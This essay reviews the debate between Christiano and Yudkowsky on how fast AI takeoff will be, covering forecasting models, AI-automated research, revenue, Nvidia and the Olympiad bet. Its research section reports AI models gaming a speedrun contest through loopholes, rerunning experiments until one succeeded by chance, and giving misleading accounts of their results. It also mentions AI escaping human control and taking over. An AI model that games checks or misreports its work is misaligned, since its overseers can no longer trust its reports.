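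In 2023, Davidson forecast that takeoff in AI capabilities would last about three years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* notes that he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. But he thought that deploying AI across the economy would take about ten years if it remained under human control, because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers would resist replacement, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. On those figures, AI would become superhuman while people were still doing much of the world's work.

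Christiano was not confident about the ten-year figure, because superhuman AI might quickly find ways around the obstacles. If AI escaped human control, he expected its impact to rise faster than its abilities, jumping suddenly when AI systems realised they could take over.

Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy. That left about an 85% chance that it would not, but $3 trillion was only about 3% of world output, far less than a doubling. His estimates also depended heavily on how hard AGI would be to build. Assuming that the computing power needed to train it was lower by a factor of 100,000 raised his probability of a takeoff in under a year from 25% to 40%.

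Surveys of AI researchers show a similar gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between capability, deployment and social change in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models. They cite a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is much larger than the 10 to 15 years by which changes in wording can move such answers.

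AI's economic effects may lag behind its benchmark scores because benchmarks exaggerate how well it does real work, as well as because adoption is slow. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their systems to do well on them. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, therefore tried leading models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65%. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six newer and older models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

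### AI research before the rest of the economy

AI companies could automate their own research long before the rest of the economy is automated. Davidson expected this because AI research involves little physical work, provides plenty of code for AI to learn from, and faces few regulations. Researchers also understand their own jobs better than other people's. A company might prefer to use its best AI to build a better one instead of selling the AI's services. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8.

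In a 2026 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will first spend some months improving its own software while physical technology hardly changes. They think a vastly superhuman AI will then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI must also automate the physical work behind AI, including making chips, before improvements can drive further improvements. That would take longer and leave visible signs in the outside world before AI could fully automate science. They still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years.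 Many people who are less worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will change physical technology slowly.

Christiano's growth prediction therefore depends heavily on whether software can improve explosively without more hardware. Tadepalli (2026) models this question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed. In the model, AI can become more capable, which means it can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient, which means it gets more done with each chip.

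An explosion needs both. If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, research has to wait for the tasks that only people can do. If it becomes more capable but not more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli writes the two conditions as

λη/β > 1 for efficiency, and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1 for capability.

Here, a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The higher β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find. λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another.

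With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited AI labour makes research at most about six times as productive as human researchers alone if AI can do half the tasks, because the remaining human tasks hold research back. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. An explosion can therefore begin without full automation, provided that the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking quickly enough.

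Tadepalli estimates from recent data that the capability ratio is 3.45 and the efficiency ratio is 1.07. The efficiency ratio could plausibly be between 0.45 and 2.52, so it may well fall below the threshold of 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations overall, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out possible shortages of chips for training new systems or running experiments. Either shortage would make an explosion harder, so 49% may be too high.

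The speed of a takeoff also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If every generation takes six months, a company gets only four in two years, however large each improvement is. Progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date, as some models predict, unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord expects the acceleration to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further. This is a reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, but it does little to support Christiano's claim, because a few very large improvements could still happen before the economy doubled.

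### How much AI research can AI already do?

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that AI has already automated a major part of AI research by writing and checking code. He cites measurements showing that the longest tasks AI could complete about half the time would have taken a skilled person around 30 seconds in 2022 and around 12 hours in early 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a brief prompt, found suitable training settings, chose the chips and ran a later stage of another model's training.

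Newer models also help researchers more than older ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and asked to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compared two AI models on a single task, so it can't show how much faster AI research as a whole has become.

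AI does best when success is easy to measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train a small image recognition system as quickly as possible, in which Fable cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.828. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade its work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to argue that success at such narrow tasks poorly predicts whether AI can do research whose results are harder to check.

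In October 2026, Epoch AI tested two AI models on a whole research project. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a new method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

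GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol would have scored 35% on a more generous count, but its method made training much slower and seems to have copied older work. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and then gave misleading accounts of their results. Owen and Bye point out that this makes AI less useful for research, because people have to check everything it reports.

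Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on data that included the human method. They still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one. Their failure is strong evidence that they could not yet replace AI researchers. But it covers only one invention, and in Tadepalli's model, how fast AI takes over research tasks matters more than whether it can already do them all.

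World output would be a poor guide to that speed, because much of the change would happen inside a few companies. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that governments reconsider their longer forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. The companies can best measure this, but competition and fear of regulation give each a reason not to share the figure.

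## Whose predictions have held up so far?

AI companies can keep quiet about how much AI speeds up their own research, but revenue, investment and economic growth are easier to track. Christiano made forecasts about all three in 2021, while Yudkowsky made few. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people as surprised by events without saying beforehand what he himself expected. Yudkowsky answered that his more confident beliefs were about what happens after AI surpasses human level. He thought they would both mostly extend current trends when forecasting the years before that, because he expected business as usual until the world suddenly began to end.

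### Coding tools and chips

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about Codex, a program for writing computer code that OpenAI had recently released. Christiano thought it was still useless to working programmers. He expected bad coding assistants to be followed by slightly less bad ones, and coding to become much faster well before any catastrophe. He guessed that revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and large numbers of programmers adopted it.

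Annual doubling from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. The market grew much faster. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that one product, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its public release. Christiano was right that coding assistants would improve through many versions and become valuable, but his revenue figure was too low by a factor of at least six. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated business such as coding tools or romantic chatbots. He deserves some credit for that, though he never made the bet.

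Yudkowsky also asked whether Christiano's view would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055". Christiano said he would be wrong if that meant AI building a shell around the sun to collect its energy, but not if things merely felt crazy. By "crazy" he meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip manufacturing expanding massively, and valuations soaring so that AI companies could invest a significant fraction of world output. He thought the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected spending to reach trillions, largely in the hope of future profit. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

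Spending has since moved much closer to what Christiano predicted. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, double that of a year earlier. About 93% of it came from data centres, a rate of roughly $430 billion a year for one supplier. Much of the equipment bought serves customers instead of research, and these purchases are still short of trillions. But investment on this scale is much easier to reconcile with Christiano's account of the years before AGI than with Yudkowsky's.

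Christiano's forecast about Nvidia itself went badly. He believed that Nvidia sold its chips at ten times their cost and that competition would wear this markup away, because Google had quickly caught up with its own chips. He expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost the same bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%, but he said that this made him like the bet even more. Five years later, Nvidia's quarterly net income was $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a 56% margin that it could not have earned if its markup had worn away.

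The mistake matters a little for the wider argument because Christiano expects large gains to disappear once many competitors are spending heavily, yet Nvidia has kept an unusual lead during the biggest investment boom in its industry. Yudkowsky had pointed out at the time that a lasting tenfold markup did not seem to fit the world Christiano described.

### How much should AI earn before takeoff?

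Christiano later proposed using AI revenue to test the two views before growth accelerates. If takeoff is slow, revenue from general AI systems should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before output starts doubling annually. If takeoff is fast, revenue will be lower, but believers in fast takeoff don't say by how much. Christiano therefore assumed that on their view the highest revenue before takeoff could fall anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely.

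There are six such steps. By the time revenue reaches $1 billion, it has passed two of them, which rules out a third of the outcomes that fast takeoff allowed. Slow takeoff implied that revenue would get this far, so the evidence favours it by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5. The last column below applies the same calculation to a starting probability of 70% for slow takeoff.

| Annual AI revenue | Share of fast-takeoff outcomes ruled out | Factor in favour of slow takeoff | Probability of slow takeoff |
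|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 78% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 82% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 88% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 93% |

Christiano guessed that revenue from large general-purpose systems would be about $1 billion in 2023 and would reach $10 billion within two or three years. Both guesses were low. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annualised revenue of OpenAI alone at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Revenue has passed the figure in the second row of the table, and OpenAI's has roughly tripled each year. At that pace, OpenAI's revenue would grow from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $10 trillion in 2031.

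One critic rejected the whole procedure because he thought AGI would need a different design from today's language models. He argued that his belief in fast takeoff therefore gave him no way to predict what language models would earn, just as the conservation of energy gives no way to predict the half-life of tritium. He also said that anyone could have predicted that AI would earn $1 billion, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry. Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about weaker systems, because if they transform the world before AGI arrives, takeoff is slow whatever their design.

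Christiano's reply is correct, but the lower rows of the table are still weaker evidence than the assumption of equal steps suggests. Hardly anyone who believed in fast takeoff denied that AI could become a $10 billion industry. Reaching $1 trillion would be much stronger evidence, since it would put AI well beyond the ordinary success of a new kind of software. Christiano admitted that the test is lopsided. No level of revenue can count in favour of a fast takeoff, which becomes visible only when it happens.

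### The Olympiad bet

The two men did agree on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

Yudkowsky and Christiano arrived at the question of when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in November 2021, while looking for a forecast on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a series of shocking results in theorem proving in 2023, followed by an Olympiad gold for AI in 2024. Christiano at first thought that gold was significantly more than five years away. He gave it about 1% by 2024 and under 4% by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for the end of 2025. Christiano doubled his estimate after looking at past contests, because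 four full solutions had been enough for gold in some years and machines could already handle several kinds of problem, including much of geometry.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the final terms in February 2022. The bet covered the contests from 2022 to 2025, and the AI had to exist before the contest it entered.

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins a gold medal under contest time limits | 8% | 16% |
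| AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | no forecast |

The "hardest problem" was normally problem 6. It was problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal, and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had thought this outcome more likely. After a gold, a reader who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much weight as Christiano's. Christiano later softened this advice because neither of them had thought about the question for very long.

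In 2024 Google's systems reached the silver-medal standard with 28 points, but took longer than the contest allows. They solved problem 6, which was algebra, but not problem 3, which was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule the hardest problem was still unsolved. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained his judging criteria in the discussion under a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept proofs in ordinary language but give no partial credit, and a company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. At one point traders there put the chance of a gold at 45%.

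Google and OpenAI both reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs for the company, and *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes its announcement that the model worked within the contest's time limits and without tools or internet access. A comment under Christiano's post records that the Manifold question resolved to yes with his confirmation, which meant that Yudkowsky had won.

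Neither system solved problem 6, a difficult combinatorics problem, so Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem held up. He had also thought that a traditional theorem prover could win gold in a lucky year, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. Language models did win gold, but without solving problem 6.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were not very informative about progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Problem 3, usually one of the two hardest, was also unusually easy that year, so the result was lucky for Yudkowsky. That doesn't excuse Christiano's forecast, because he had allowed for lucky years when he chose 8%. Before the contest, he said that progress in mathematics had been near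 the 90th percentile of what he expected.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both increases would be somewhat smaller if the hardest problems remained unsolved. He reasoned that a gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on the slow, smooth growth of AI models.

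The bet is still a poor test of his main argument. Companies had invested little in theorem proving, so a jump there doesn't contradict his claim that progress is smooth where many people are competing. He also expected it to have little economic effect. The result shows that AI improved at one kind of reasoning faster than he expected.

### Mathematics and economic growth

Mathematics has moved even faster since then. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

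In 2021, Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. In mathematics, AI went from a silver-medal score in a school contest to a Millennium Prize problem in 26 months. That is hard to call slow, but it is much longer than the days or weeks that some people associated with a fast takeoff.

The economy shows nothing similar. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Much of the money is spent on imports, such as chips, which count as output in the countries that make them, so the effect on the world could be larger than the US figure. But Nvidia's data-centre sales are only about 0.4% of world output. They doubled in a year, an increase equal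 to about 0.2 percentage points of world growth.

Christiano thought it very likely that, before any catastrophe, the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year, up from the usual 3% or so. He warned that this might come too late to be useful evidence. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve unless someone used AI to swing public opinion towards building more houses. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would sound like the start of Christiano's prediction coming true.

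No such year has come. Christiano has not lost, because he set no date. Yudkowsky could win only when it was too late to collect. Christiano later suggested an earlier payout, for instance if the economy grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before, but they never agreed on terms.

Each year of ordinary growth makes an early slow takeoff harder. If AGI were to double output during 2029, a slow takeoff would require output to have already doubled over the previous four years. With growth of about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, the economy would have to grow by 37% a year in 2027 and 2028.

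Proofs are worth little money, which explains the contrast between mathematics and growth more directly than Yudkowsky's doubt that clever AI would get past regulators and into the output figures, since nobody needs a licence to prove a theorem. The company Mechanize, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, estimated that automating mathematics would create less than 1% of the value of automating software engineering. The post objects that this ignores the new uses people would find for cheap mathematics. Either way, these results show that AI can become extraordinary at something without visibly changing output, but they don't settle whether regulation will hold back the more valuable uses.

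### Christiano's changing odds

In 2021 Christiano gave slow takeoff a probability of about 70%, and gave perhaps 10 to 20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. Yudkowsky gave no number for Christiano's growth test, but he endorsed a description of his view in which the probability of a slow takeoff was far below 30%, because so many things would have to go right. AI would have to be capable enough to double the economy without leading to superintelligence within four years, companies would have to use it widely, and regulators would have to let them. Kokotajlo, who shared much of this reasoning, gave about 85% to a fast takeoff by the same test.

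Christiano has since become less confident that takeoff will be slow. His discussion of human and AI output had already lowered his probability of a slow takeoff to between 50 and 60%. In 2026 a LessWrong commenter who had spoken with him a few days earlier reported that it was now 40%, but didn't give his reasons. If the report is right, he now thinks his 2018 prediction will probably fail, even though AI revenue has grown faster than he forecast. Faster progress could explain both changes if it leaves less time for AI to spread through the economy before AGI arrives.

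Other people's verdicts depend on which part of the debate they look at. One commenter who reread part of the 2021 exchange in 2025 thought Christiano came out mildly ahead, because he had predicted larger revenue and investment before AGI and a smoother rise in coding ability. They counted Nvidia and the Olympiad in Yudkowsky's favor, and found the comparison difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident forecasts. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute remembered Yudkowsky's earlier position as implying a much faster takeoff than "a few years". It had seemed to mean that AI would go from almost no intellectual ability to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

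Defenders of fast takeoff reply that the decisive period has not begun. One admitted that progress had been mildly smoother than expected, but said the argument was always about what happens once AI can take over AI research. He offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail, because AI was growing more powerful much faster than it was producing economic value. In 2026, another critic cited Christiano's own description of a slow takeoff, in which very powerful AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. The critic argued that the world had plainly not changed that much yet, so anyone who believed that takeoff was already under way, or that AGI was only a few years off, was describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.
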